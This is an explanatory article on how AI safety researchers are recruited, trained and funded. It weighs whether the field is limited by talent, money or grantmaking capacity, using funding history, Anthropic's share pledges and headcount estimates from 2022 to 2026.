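# Talent Pipelines in AI Safety: How Researchers Are Found, Trained and Funded, and Whether People or Money Are the Limit

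## What the talent pipeline is and what a bottleneck means

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. One part is alignment research, which aims to make those systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Other parts include testing models for dangerous abilities, securing them against theft and advising governments on rules. University degrees only partly prepare people for this work. *How to turn money into AI safety?* (Charlie Steiner, 2021) described the "obvious path" as a degree in computer science, mathematics, philosophy or public policy with a lot of self-study on the side. Clubs, online courses, bootcamps and fellowships now supply much of what the degrees leave out. The talent pipeline is the whole sequence from first contact with the field to a paid job.

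People enter the pipeline as students, software engineers, academics from other fields or civil servants. Training programmes teach and sort them. Some then get jobs at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, universities, or government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Funders pay for most of the training and much of the nonprofit research, while the companies pay their own safety staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The remit of one of its teams is roughly to increase the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes, as a member explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

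These groups overlap. Employees of the AI companies mentor in the training programmes, and some programmes give grants. Those who say the field needs more people often run the courses that would supply them. MATS (2026), a research fellowship, calls itself a nonprofit "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck", which is a fair description of its purpose but not independent evidence that the bottleneck exists.

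### The usual route into research

The standard route is a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS, then a job as a junior researcher and eventually as a senior one.

BlueDot Impact runs free online group courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge, and it reports in *About us* that over 10,000 people have taken its courses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine-learning bootcamp of four to five weeks, held in person in London. Participants build a language model from scratch, practise methods for examining what happens inside one, train systems by reinforcement learning, design tests of model behaviour and finish with a project.

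SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It pairs each newcomer with an experienced mentor for a three-month project, and offered more than 130 such projects in spring 2026. Kairos, a field-building organisation (one that works to enlarge or improve the field), runs SPAR. MATS, a funded fellowship mainly in Berkeley and London, is the most intensive step. Its winter 2027 edition is twelve weeks long. Fellows do research under mentors from the companies, nonprofits and government institutes that might later hire them.

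A BlueDot course can take thousands of people because it uses very little of any researcher's time, while each MATS place uses a lot.

Few people need to take every step, or take them in order. In the report on its eighth round, ARENA (2026) describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Of the 26 people who finished that round, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, and 8 came from AI safety work or another fellowship. The route leads to research jobs, and people who would rather run programmes or organisations have no route as standard.

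The early steps of the pipeline resemble a farm team in baseball, a lower-league club that develops players for a major-league club and, by letting them play, shows which of them are good. University clubs and introductory courses do both jobs for AI safety. A course that taught its students little they could not have read for themselves might still be worth running if it showed who finishes difficult work and who has sensible ideas about it. The comparison is less apt at the top, because a major-league club has a fixed roster and each player promoted takes a place from another. The number of jobs in AI safety is not fixed, and the argument about bottlenecks is largely about what would make it grow.

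### Three ways to be constrained

A bottleneck is the input that would most raise the field's useful output if there were a little more of it, given what else is available. A field with very few researchers might still gain more from another million dollars than from another applicant.

The claim that talent is the scarce input became prominent through 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The organisation's article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as talent-constrained, for some type of talent, if adding a paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. In the article's version for economists, the elasticity of output (its percentage rise for a one per cent rise in an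 input) is much higher for the talent than for the money needed to hire it at market rates.

*Constraints on effective altruism*, on the EA Forum, compares two organisations that have ten staff each and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has turned away good candidates because it could not afford them. Money for an extra salary would not help A, which already has money it cannot spend, but a suitable worker would add something at once, so A is talent-constrained. B could use the same money to hire someone it had turned away, so the money is worth about as much to B as a new worker whose pay somebody else covers. B is funding-constrained, because it could not hire any additional candidates without more money.

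The third term comes from *EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 essay about effective altruism in general. A field is vetting-constrained when another unit of careful judgement about whom and what to fund would add more than another dollar or another applicant. The essay described billions of dollars, capable people without jobs, and ten to twenty young organisations that wanted to use the money to employ those people. It argued that no one had the time to check whether the organisations were any good.

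The evidence in the essay was anecdotal. One start-up had approached at least four grantmaking organisations. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and said it lacked the capacity to review the application. The author conceded that high standards probably explained some of the refusals. A manager of a fund for building the movement itself replied that it had received fewer applications than expected, had funded roughly a quarter of them, and was short of projects, with time to spare. So the claim about vetting was true of some funders but not others in the same year. Steiner applied the idea to AI safety. He thought grantmakers without time to investigate would rely on credentials and reputation, and so pass over unknown founders.

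Constraints also differ by employer, so the claim that the field is "talent-constrained" is at best true on average. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who say that universities have plenty of students who want to work on AI but cannot match companies' spending on computing. An academic who replied to Steiner's essay reported having no large computing cluster, no research engineers, and safety projects more than a year old that still had nobody to carry them out.

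80,000 Hours suggested measuring a talent bottleneck by asking leaders how much money they would trade for a hire. It had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding an "especially good researcher" was worth to them. The lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions. The sample was tiny, and the question was about an exceptional hire, whom almost any laboratory would value highly. 80,000 Hours' later article *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) added a caution that applies to all surveys of this kind: employers may put a huge value on people they have already hired without wanting to hire more, because a hiring round takes time and money and carries risk.

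### Why a shortage and a queue can exist together

80,000 Hours wrote the 2018 article, a list of nine misconceptions, because the earlier message had caused problems. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how talented people, especially recent graduates without on-the-job skills, heard that the movement needed talent, failed to find jobs in it and became disillusioned.

The main correction was that fields lack specific skills and seldom lack talent in general. An employer struggles to hire because it wants an unusual combination of skills that few applicants have. 80,000 Hours calculated that if a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, an employer three times as keen as usual would accept between 3 and 30 per cent and still turn most people away. An employer can therefore need more people even after rejecting hundreds, because it needs different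 people from those it rejected.

But the rejected applicants may have the skills, and the employer may have no place for them. Marius Hobbhahn made this case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after founding Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. From his own hiring round and the rejections he saw elsewhere, he guessed that suitable people outnumbered places by a factor of 2 to 20. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure counts those who could contribute within half a year, given decent mentorship. The size of the surplus therefore depends on whether someone is free to supervise new people. Hobbhahn said that he had no solid method and that, as a founder, he was biased.

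The two explanations call for different remedies. If applicants lack the skills, the field should train people differently. If employers lack room, more training only adds to the number of people waiting for jobs, and the field needs new organisations or more supervisors. Rejection figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. ARENA received 571 applications for the round that 26 people finished, so demand for places far exceeded supply, but these figures don't measure how many of the other applicants would have made good researchers.

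### A worked example

An invented example makes the logic exact. Suppose that a research team needs one mentor, three junior researchers and $1 million a year, in exactly those proportions. The field has $10 million a year, 4 mentors and 30 juniors. The money would pay for ten teams and the juniors would staff ten, but the mentors can lead only four, so the field forms four:

teams = min(money ÷ $1 million, mentors ÷ 1, juniors ÷ 3) = min(10, 4, 10) = 4

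Those teams use $4 million and 12 juniors. Another $6 million is unspent, and 18 juniors, 60 per cent of the total, have no job, although all of them may be competent. The table shows what happens when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Money | Mentors | Juniors | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| Twice the money | $20m | 4 | 30 | 4 |
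| Twice the juniors | $10m | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| One more mentor | $10m | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Money falls by $7m | $3m | 4 | 30 | 3 |

At the starting point, more money or another junior would add nothing, while another mentor would add a whole team. Someone could conclude that the field has too many people by looking only at the idle juniors, or too few by looking only at the idle money. In the last row, the field has become funding-constrained even though nobody's skills have changed, and a fifth mentor would add nothing.

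Vetting is another input. If the funders had time to examine only three proposals a year, the field would form three teams from the original quantities of money, mentors and juniors, and adding more of these would not increase the number of teams.

Real teams are less rigid than this. A mentor can take on a fourth junior by giving the other three less attention, and some juniors can work alone. Hobbhahn thought that many fairly junior people would already make decent mentors, while Steiner held that a new hire without a track record needs supervision from someone the organisation trusts. The more easily one input can replace another, the less a shortage of any one of them limits the team. This is why 80,000 Hours treats bottlenecks as a matter of degree and says donations usually remain valuable even when the main shortage is a skill.

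### Why the limit moves

80,000 Hours accepted in 2015 that money always converts into talent at some rate, but argued that the conversion is hard and slow in talent-constrained causes. This is a reply to the obvious objection that money can fix a talent shortage. According to that objection, if a mentor is worth a whole team and $6 million sits idle, somebody should offer mentors more pay or train new ones.

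Offering higher pay to attract a new hire costs more than that person's salary when existing staff get raises too. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff must offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh, it has to raise everyone's pay to be fair. The ten raises add up to one old salary, so together with the newcomer's own pay, the eleventh person costs about twice as much as each of the others did. Higher pay also does little to attract people who care mainly about other things.

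Training takes years. Suppose that in the invented field three of the twelve employed juniors are ready to lead teams after four years. The field then has 7 mentors and 27 juniors, and can form seven teams with the same yearly budget. If the idle money helped those three develop, it was useful, but the benefit came only in the fifth year. Steiner concluded from this kind of delay that organisations that want to be large later have to grow early, because every new hire takes up the time of someone established. MATS has begun to expand in this way. In 2026 it added an autumn cohort and moved to three fellowships a year.

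Money can arrive much faster than that. 80,000 Hours traced the shortage it saw in 2018 to the years from 2014, when Open Philanthropy and other large funders entered the field and raised demand for certain jobs faster than the supply of people could grow. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money to improve AI safety* predicts the same difficulty if sharply rising AI company valuations lead to many new donations, because many projects are held up by a lack of good researchers or of a founder with the right talent and knowledge.

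Shortages can also ease quickly. By 2018, some jobs that had been hard to fill two years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish among the best. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that higher salaries would not do much for AI safety research because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. The second reason no longer holds. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold over three years. The first still holds for anyone who hopes to lead a team. This matters because an employer who names its greatest need usually has the next year in mind, while a student who chooses a career based on that answer may not be ready to meet the need for another five or ten years.

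## How much money there is, and when it has been the limit

In 2021 donors to AI safety had more money than they knew how to spend. By the middle of 2023 funders were rejecting projects they liked. In 2026 the largest funder says millions of dollars are going unspent because it has too few staff to make the grants. The field grew throughout, so these shifts came mostly from changes in funding.

### The surplus of 2021

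Steiner wrote *How to turn money into AI safety?* because he had heard "through the grapevine" that donors were holding back money they would gladly have spent on safety. He gave no figures and was not a funder. He did not think talent was the bottleneck. In his view, the field lacked training for capable people in particular lines of research, groups to employ them afterwards, and funders able to check their work.

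Steiner therefore proposed that research organisations run internships of two to five years, long enough for a newcomer to produce something mainly their own. He wanted funders to pay for these directly, because supervising beginners reduces an organisation's research output. He also proposed that established researchers leave to found new groups, since funders already trust them. He thought a founder without a reputation should offer something that a funder can check quickly. One example was the hotel where he was staying, which housed people working on effective altruist projects. He could explain it in ten seconds and prove that it existed with a few photographs.

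He also raised the cheaper option of lowering the standard for small grants and accepting many failures, as an investor does with risky shares whose prices don't move together. A large new donor soon tried something similar.

### The shortage of 2023

The donor was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed in November 2022. Eight months later, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant, reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that grantmakers were running out of money before they ran out of promising projects. For years, they had told Wentworth that the projects ran out first.

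His evidence came from conversations. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that summer, had far more applications that met a basic standard than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own work, could not afford everything it wanted to support. He said he was not a grantmaker and did not know whether the shortage would last.

One commenter on his post blamed how FTX had grown the field. FTX set a low bar for grants, which started many projects and encouraged even more people to join. After the collapse, some promised grants never arrived, and some groups were afraid to spend what they had received in case creditors claimed it back. The newcomers and the projects left short of money then applied to the remaining funders at the same time.

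The only precise estimate of the shortage is small. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), the fund manager Linchuan Zhang expected the Long-Term Future Fund to fall short by $450,000 a month for six months, or $2.7 million in all. That is less than 4 per cent of the more than $70 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent on AI safety in 2022, by another commenter's count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, increased its giving to AI safety from about $7 million in 2022 to about $13 million in the first round of 2023.

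The commenter who had counted Open Philanthropy's grants thought that grant size explained much of why nobody filled the gap. Open Philanthropy made 53 safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. A grant to a well-known organisation probably takes about as much administrative work as one to an unknown person, and the decision is easier. A funder short of staff will therefore favour large grants, so Redwood Research might get $1 million more easily than an individual gets $10,000.

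But a lack of staff does not explain why Open Philanthropy had also raised its own bar for funding after the FTX collapse. It said it did so because less money was available overall. The best reading of 2023 is that money was tighter for everyone and very tight for individuals and small projects, while the largest funder was also short of people to assess proposals.

Wentworth told donors who had been holding back to give now. He thought that earning money to donate might again be a useful career, and that grants to train junior people made much less sense. A commenter from FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was more cautious, saying that FAR AI would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than receive that person's donations, although the comparison was "a lot closer than it used to be". By 80,000 Hours' definition, FAR AI was still slightly talent-constrained during a funding shortage.

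The shortage was not well publicised. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023) describes someone who had spent about six months asking several people whether to do alignment research or to earn and donate, none of whom had mentioned that the field was short of funds. Meanwhile, one of Wentworth's commenters had heard of rich people offering money to professors who had no good way to spend it.

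### The position in 2026

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, expects the organization to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main source of money (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). That is roughly fourteen times the 2022 figure, but it is a forecast, whereas the 2022 figure counts grants already made, and the two may not cover quite the same work.

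He also says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years. This claim is much weaker, because the donors only hope to spend the money and the total includes investments as well as gifts. It also comes from a recruitment notice, whose argument for hiring more grantmakers, which others dispute, depends on there being a lot of money to allocate.

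The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might want other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. Its need might be new, or its renewal might be awaiting review. Or it might want the money for work that would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires.

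People arguing about whether "the field" has enough money can easily miss that last reason. A funder that has plenty of money but expects better opportunities next year can sensibly turn down a useful project, leaving that project short of money.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026) reported that the company set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, which could value it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent higher but fell below $83 within a week.

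Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL (2026). It is voluntary, and the founders can withdraw it (Dagens PS, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, 2026).

Anthropic's employees have made their own pledges to causes they choose, and the company matches them, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026), citing a TechCrunch estimate, puts the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to honour pledges made before 30 September.

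Anthropic has also put nearly 850 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At about $95 a share, the fund is worth roughly $80 billion. The fund's stake may grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than half from the listing price, with the first step at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which can give to nonprofits or pay people directly, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

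Most of the founders' and employees' shares are still under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed time after a listing. The basic term is 180 days for most holders and 365 for the co-founders, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* (2026). Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026) reports that the largest single release in the company's prospectus timetable, of up to 3 billion shares, will come by mid-May 2027. The founders must hold most of their shares until November 2027, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

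Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. Even after that, most staff will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

A gift of shares may also take years to become a grant. Some employees will give to donor-advised funds, which hold donations and pay them out later on the donor's recommendation. Until then, no safety group receives the money, even though the donor has already given it away.

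| Money | Approximate size | Position in late November 2026 | Who chooses the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' AI grants | $1bn in 2026 | Expected spending for the year | Coefficient Giving, within AI |
| Founders' pledge | $112bn at $83 a share | Revocable promise, most shares locked until November 2027 | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | $23bn | Promises, most shares locked until spring 2027 | Each employee |
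| Company match | $53bn | Shares held in reserve | The employee whose gift it matches |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80bn at $95 a share | Shares that Anthropic owns | Anthropic |

Only the first row of the table is money for AI, so the sum of the rows is not the budget for AI safety. The sum may also count some shares twice, because the founders' pledge may overlap with the employees' pledges.

The Public Benefit Fund is the least likely of these to pay for safety research. Anthropic says that its safety work will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Its first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. The founders' and employees' giving is harder to predict. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research, but effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal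 welfare. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year.

Even a tenth of the employees' pledges and the match, which total $76 billion, would matter to AI safety. Spread over ten years, it would come to $760 million a year, about three-quarters of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026. If the share price halved, so would the sum. Groups that hired staff counting on these pledges would be taking a risk that grantees took with FTX, since the money depends on how well one company does. But Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so anyone can see what the pledges are worth.

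OpenAI's wealth could be larger still. A nonprofit foundation holds 26 per cent of the company and appoints its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, but that looks out of date. OpenAI put its own worth at $852 billion in March, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). At that valuation the foundation's stake would be worth about $220 billion, unless later investors have diluted it. Neither figure shows how much the foundation will grant or to whom.

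### Turning money into people

Even when the field has sums of this size and too few people to spend them on, the programmes that find and train researchers may be short of money for outreach, courses and trainers' salaries. Many researchers who take the danger from AI seriously think that very few people can make real progress on alignment, and they conclude that talent is the limit. But if such people are rare and valuable, the field has more reason to pay for finding them, just as professional basketball teams will look at almost anyone who is tall enough because so few people are.

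As a hypothetical example, if it costs $20,000 to find, train and test one candidate, and one in 100 proves able to do the work, each success costs $2 million. That is worth paying for an organisation that would give up $5 million for such a person. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, each success costs $20 million, and the same organisation should stop. Raising the bar makes each success more valuable but also more expensive, so a very high bar justifies more spending only if the value rises faster than the cost.

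A commenter on Steiner's essay doubted that money could buy the training at all, because nobody yet understood the problem well enough to write the textbook or choose which skills to teach. For the same reason, he argued, existing organisations could not divide the problem into pieces for new staff. Another commenter replied that a field in that state needs many people trying different directions separately, and that they could start without a textbook or a supervisor. The first agreed that this would work on a small scale, but expected that with a lot of money behind it, people would aim at whatever pleased the funders, who have trouble telling good research from bad.

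The FTX episode suggests that money can attract people quickly. It also shows that funding can disappear while those people are still in the field. Wentworth's advice in 2023 was reasonable for a funder with no money, since there is little point in training people whom nobody can afford to employ. But if the field trains people only when funding is plentiful, it will have fewer experienced researchers when the next surplus comes.

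Founders are also scarce, but Muehlhauser gives some evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff find more of them when they spend more time looking. Much of their success has come from people outside their own networks. Searching takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications does.

### Whether safety groups can criticise their donors

Some safety groups test Anthropic's models, and others campaign for laws that would restrict the company. If most of their income came from people who grew rich at Anthropic, they might find it harder to say that Anthropic was doing something dangerous.

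This could happen without anyone making a threat. Employees will tend to fund work they find sensible, and people who chose to work at Anthropic are less likely than most to see sense in calls for the company to stop. A group that designs voluntary tests could grow while a group that wants development halted did not, even if every donor gave in good faith. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares would also have less to give if a report lowered the share price.

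Coefficient Giving has ties to this wealth. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, the amount it can give away still rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation.

One reply is that the new donors will make the field less dependent on a single funder. In 2023 the commenter from FAR AI complained that most people's funding came, directly or indirectly, from Open Philanthropy. He thought Open Philanthropy used its power carefully, for instance by giving final grants to groups it stopped supporting, but that the arrangement was still unhealthy. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who don't all agree with one another or with the company, and some may fund its critics. Governments and older foundations also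 pay for safety work, and could pay for more.

The reply is partly right, because a group with fifty donors can risk offending one of them. But fifty donors who share an employer and hold the same stock might all take offence at the same report, so they offer less protection than fifty unconnected donors would. Anthropic also says that it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This keeps the company from buying political support with them, but it also means that the fund can't pay anyone to lobby for stricter rules on Anthropic.

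Most of the pledged money has not yet reached any safety group, so there is no record to judge by. In a few years, it should be possible to compare how fast funding has grown for groups that want binding limits on AI companies with how fast it has grown for groups whose work the companies can use.

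## How many people work on AI safety, and how many are arriving

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety. Estimates since 2025 range from 1,100 to "a few thousand", mostly because the people making them disagree about whom to count. Several rely on the work of one person, Stephen McAleese, who counted the people in the field in 2022 and in September 2025.

### The counts of 2022 and 2023

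In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 100 technical researchers, in ten groups of about ten. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, went through organisations one at a time and estimated 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. He included research meant to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each worked 20 hours a week counted as one. He preferred to use web pages that listed an organisation's researchers. When there wasn't one, he asked someone who worked there, counted the names on its safety papers or looked at LinkedIn.

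His largest entry was "other", with 80 people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but belonged to none of the organisations he listed. They included independent researchers, students and participants in programmes such as MATS, so his total for the field includes some people who were still in training.

The usual figure for 2023 comes from Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, though people sometimes credit it to Todd. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), Hilton estimated 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. He left out trainees and anyone whose work bore only indirectly on existential risk. He made three estimates and took their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which a single very high figure raises less than it would an ordinary average.

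| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The bottom row adds up to 419, which is the source of the "around 400" figure. Leech's approach gives nearly three times as many technical researchers as AI Watch, probably because it includes a share of ordinary academic computer science. Hilton's estimate uses McAleese's count as one of its three inputs, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

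Hilton spent about two days on the estimate of 400, which replaced an earlier one of 300. He said the rise reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. But 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* compares the old figure of 300 for 2022 with 1,100 for 2025 to show how much the field has grown. Starting from 400 instead lowers the growth factor from about 3.7 to 2.75.

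One reader of 80,000 Hours' estimate objected to counting people who work "directly" on existential risk, because many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work. This problem affects every count of the field. Two people might do the same research on making language models harder to manipulate, but a count is likely to include only the one whose employer calls itself an AI safety organisation.

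### The count of September 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field has 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed the number of staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. For non-technical groups, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

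Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the revised version has 604 technical FTEs instead of 620. McAleese listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had listed 10.

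The larger omissions are probably company staff and academics. McAleese estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He counted teams that work full-time on safety, judging their size partly from published research, and accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. His non-technical list omits Anthropic. He also agreed with a critic that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. The critic named Chinese research institutes as a further gap. In 2024, McAleese had already written in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic work had probably grown faster than the new organisations.

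Another reader tried to estimate the undercount. McAleese's figures for past years had risen between his two counts, which suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If the same is true of the present, the reader argued, the real number is 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations but had also changed his model. He previously assumed that an organisation grew steadily from its founding, but now assumes that it had its present staff in every year since then, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Some of the upward revision comes from this change, so the reader's range is probably too high if it rests on the revisions alone.

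The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was, because it inflates the figures for earlier years. McAleese reports that technical FTEs grow by 21 per cent a year, but his two headline figures, 300 and 600, imply 26 per cent a year over three years. The non-technical total rose fivefold in the same period, but much of that rise may come from a change in whom he counted. In 2022 he counted researchers, but in 2025 he also included campaigners at Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator and the largest entry on the list.

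### The estimates of 2026

Nobody has repeated the count in 2026. In May Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's recruitment post, extended McAleese's totals along an exponential curve and got about 1,400 FTEs. He used the figure to argue that the field already has plenty of grantmakers. Growing 1,100 for eight months at 40 per cent a year, the rate that takes 400 to 1,100 in three years, gives about the same result. But some of that growth comes from the change in definition. If the whole field had grown at 26 per cent a year, the rate for technical work, the estimate would be nearer 1,300.

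A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing personally under the name "cb", expected 1,400 to be an underestimate because they thought McAleese had undercounted staff at the AI companies and missed academics doing relevant research. The grantmaker had no better figure. Even if 1,400 is too high an extrapolation from McAleese's count, the true number may be higher.

In a February article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) also calls 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Kairos and Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area centre that hosts safety researchers and runs fellowships, wrote in spring 2026 that there were a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in roles such as programme management, recruiting and operations. They gave no breakdown and were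 announcing a programme to train people for the second group.

| Estimate | Date | Result | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2022 | 400 FTEs | Researchers at listed organisations, independent researchers and some trainees |
| Hilton | January 2023 | 400 FTEs | People working directly on existential risk, without trainees |
| McAleese | September 2025 | 1,100 FTEs | Staff of organisations he linked to AI safety, including campaigners and officials |
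| Qureshi | February 2026 | A few thousand people | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI |
| Kairos and Constellation | Spring 2026 | A few thousand researchers, a few hundred others | No stated definition of a researcher |
| Abramovitch | May 2026 | 1,400 FTEs | The same groups as in McAleese's counts |

Kairos and Constellation divide the field differently from McAleese. They count a policy researcher at a think tank as a researcher, while he counts the same person as non-technical. Their figures are even harder to reconcile with Hilton's. He estimated that about 800 people had complementary roles in 2023, twice as many as worked on the problem directly, while Kairos and Constellation count roughly ten researchers for every person in another role. This may be partly because Hilton's figure covers all support staff, including accountants. But his 90 per cent interval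 ran from 2 to 2,357, so he had almost no information about this group, and I would not infer a trend from the difference.

Whether the field is big enough depends on which total is right. In the comments on his 2025 count, McAleese suggested that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists. The field is well short of that size by his own count and roughly that size by Qureshi's. The standard is loose, though. McAleese got the figures from ChatGPT, and he acknowledged that comparable efforts ranged from one person (Newton, working out gravitation) to 400,000 (the Apollo programme). 80,000 Hours instead compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

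### Why 2,000 new fellows do not double the field

Kairos and Constellation expect about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. Roughly seven programmes for other roles will train about 300 more. The research fellowships alone would train more people in a year than McAleese found in the field.

Much of the apparent surge in new people comes from comparing places on courses with full-time jobs. Someone who does a SPAR project in spring and MATS in autumn takes two places, and the standard route encourages this. Some programmes are part-time, and a fellow who works ten hours a week for three months supplies about a sixteenth of a full-time year. Some participants, including some in ARENA's eighth round, already work in AI safety and go back to the same job with better skills. Many are students who return to their degrees. Others look for a safety job and don't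 find one, and some people already in the field leave it.

An invented example shows how quickly the number can shrink. Suppose that the programmes offer 2,250 places and that the average participant takes 1.25 of them, which makes 1,800 people. If a quarter already have safety jobs, 1,350 are new. If 40 per cent of those find a post within a year, 540 join the field. If the field starts with 1,400 people and a tenth of them leave, the net gain is 400:

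(2,250 ÷ 1.25) × 0.75 × 0.40 − 140 = 400

That is growth of 29 per cent, well short of doubling. Every proportion here is made up, because nobody has published the real ones for all the programmes combined. MATS reports that most of its graduates stay in the field, but it is among the most selective of the twenty programmes and may not be typical.

Uncertainty about the size of the field makes it harder to judge whether it is training too many people. If the number of jobs grows by 26 per cent a year, a field of 1,400 would add 364 posts, or one for every six research fellows, while a field of 3,000 would add 780, or one for every three. Hobbhahn's claim that suitable people far outnumber places looks much stronger in the first case than in the second, and we can't tell from the available counts which case is closer to the truth.

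These figures also don't show by themselves that the field trains too few people for roles outside research. Kairos and Constellation point out that 300 fellows are training for those roles, compared with more than 2,000 for research. But they also estimate that a few hundred people work in those roles and a few thousand in research, so both groups have very roughly one fellow in training for each person at work. To make their case, they need evidence of which vacancies employers fail to fill.

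### What no count measures

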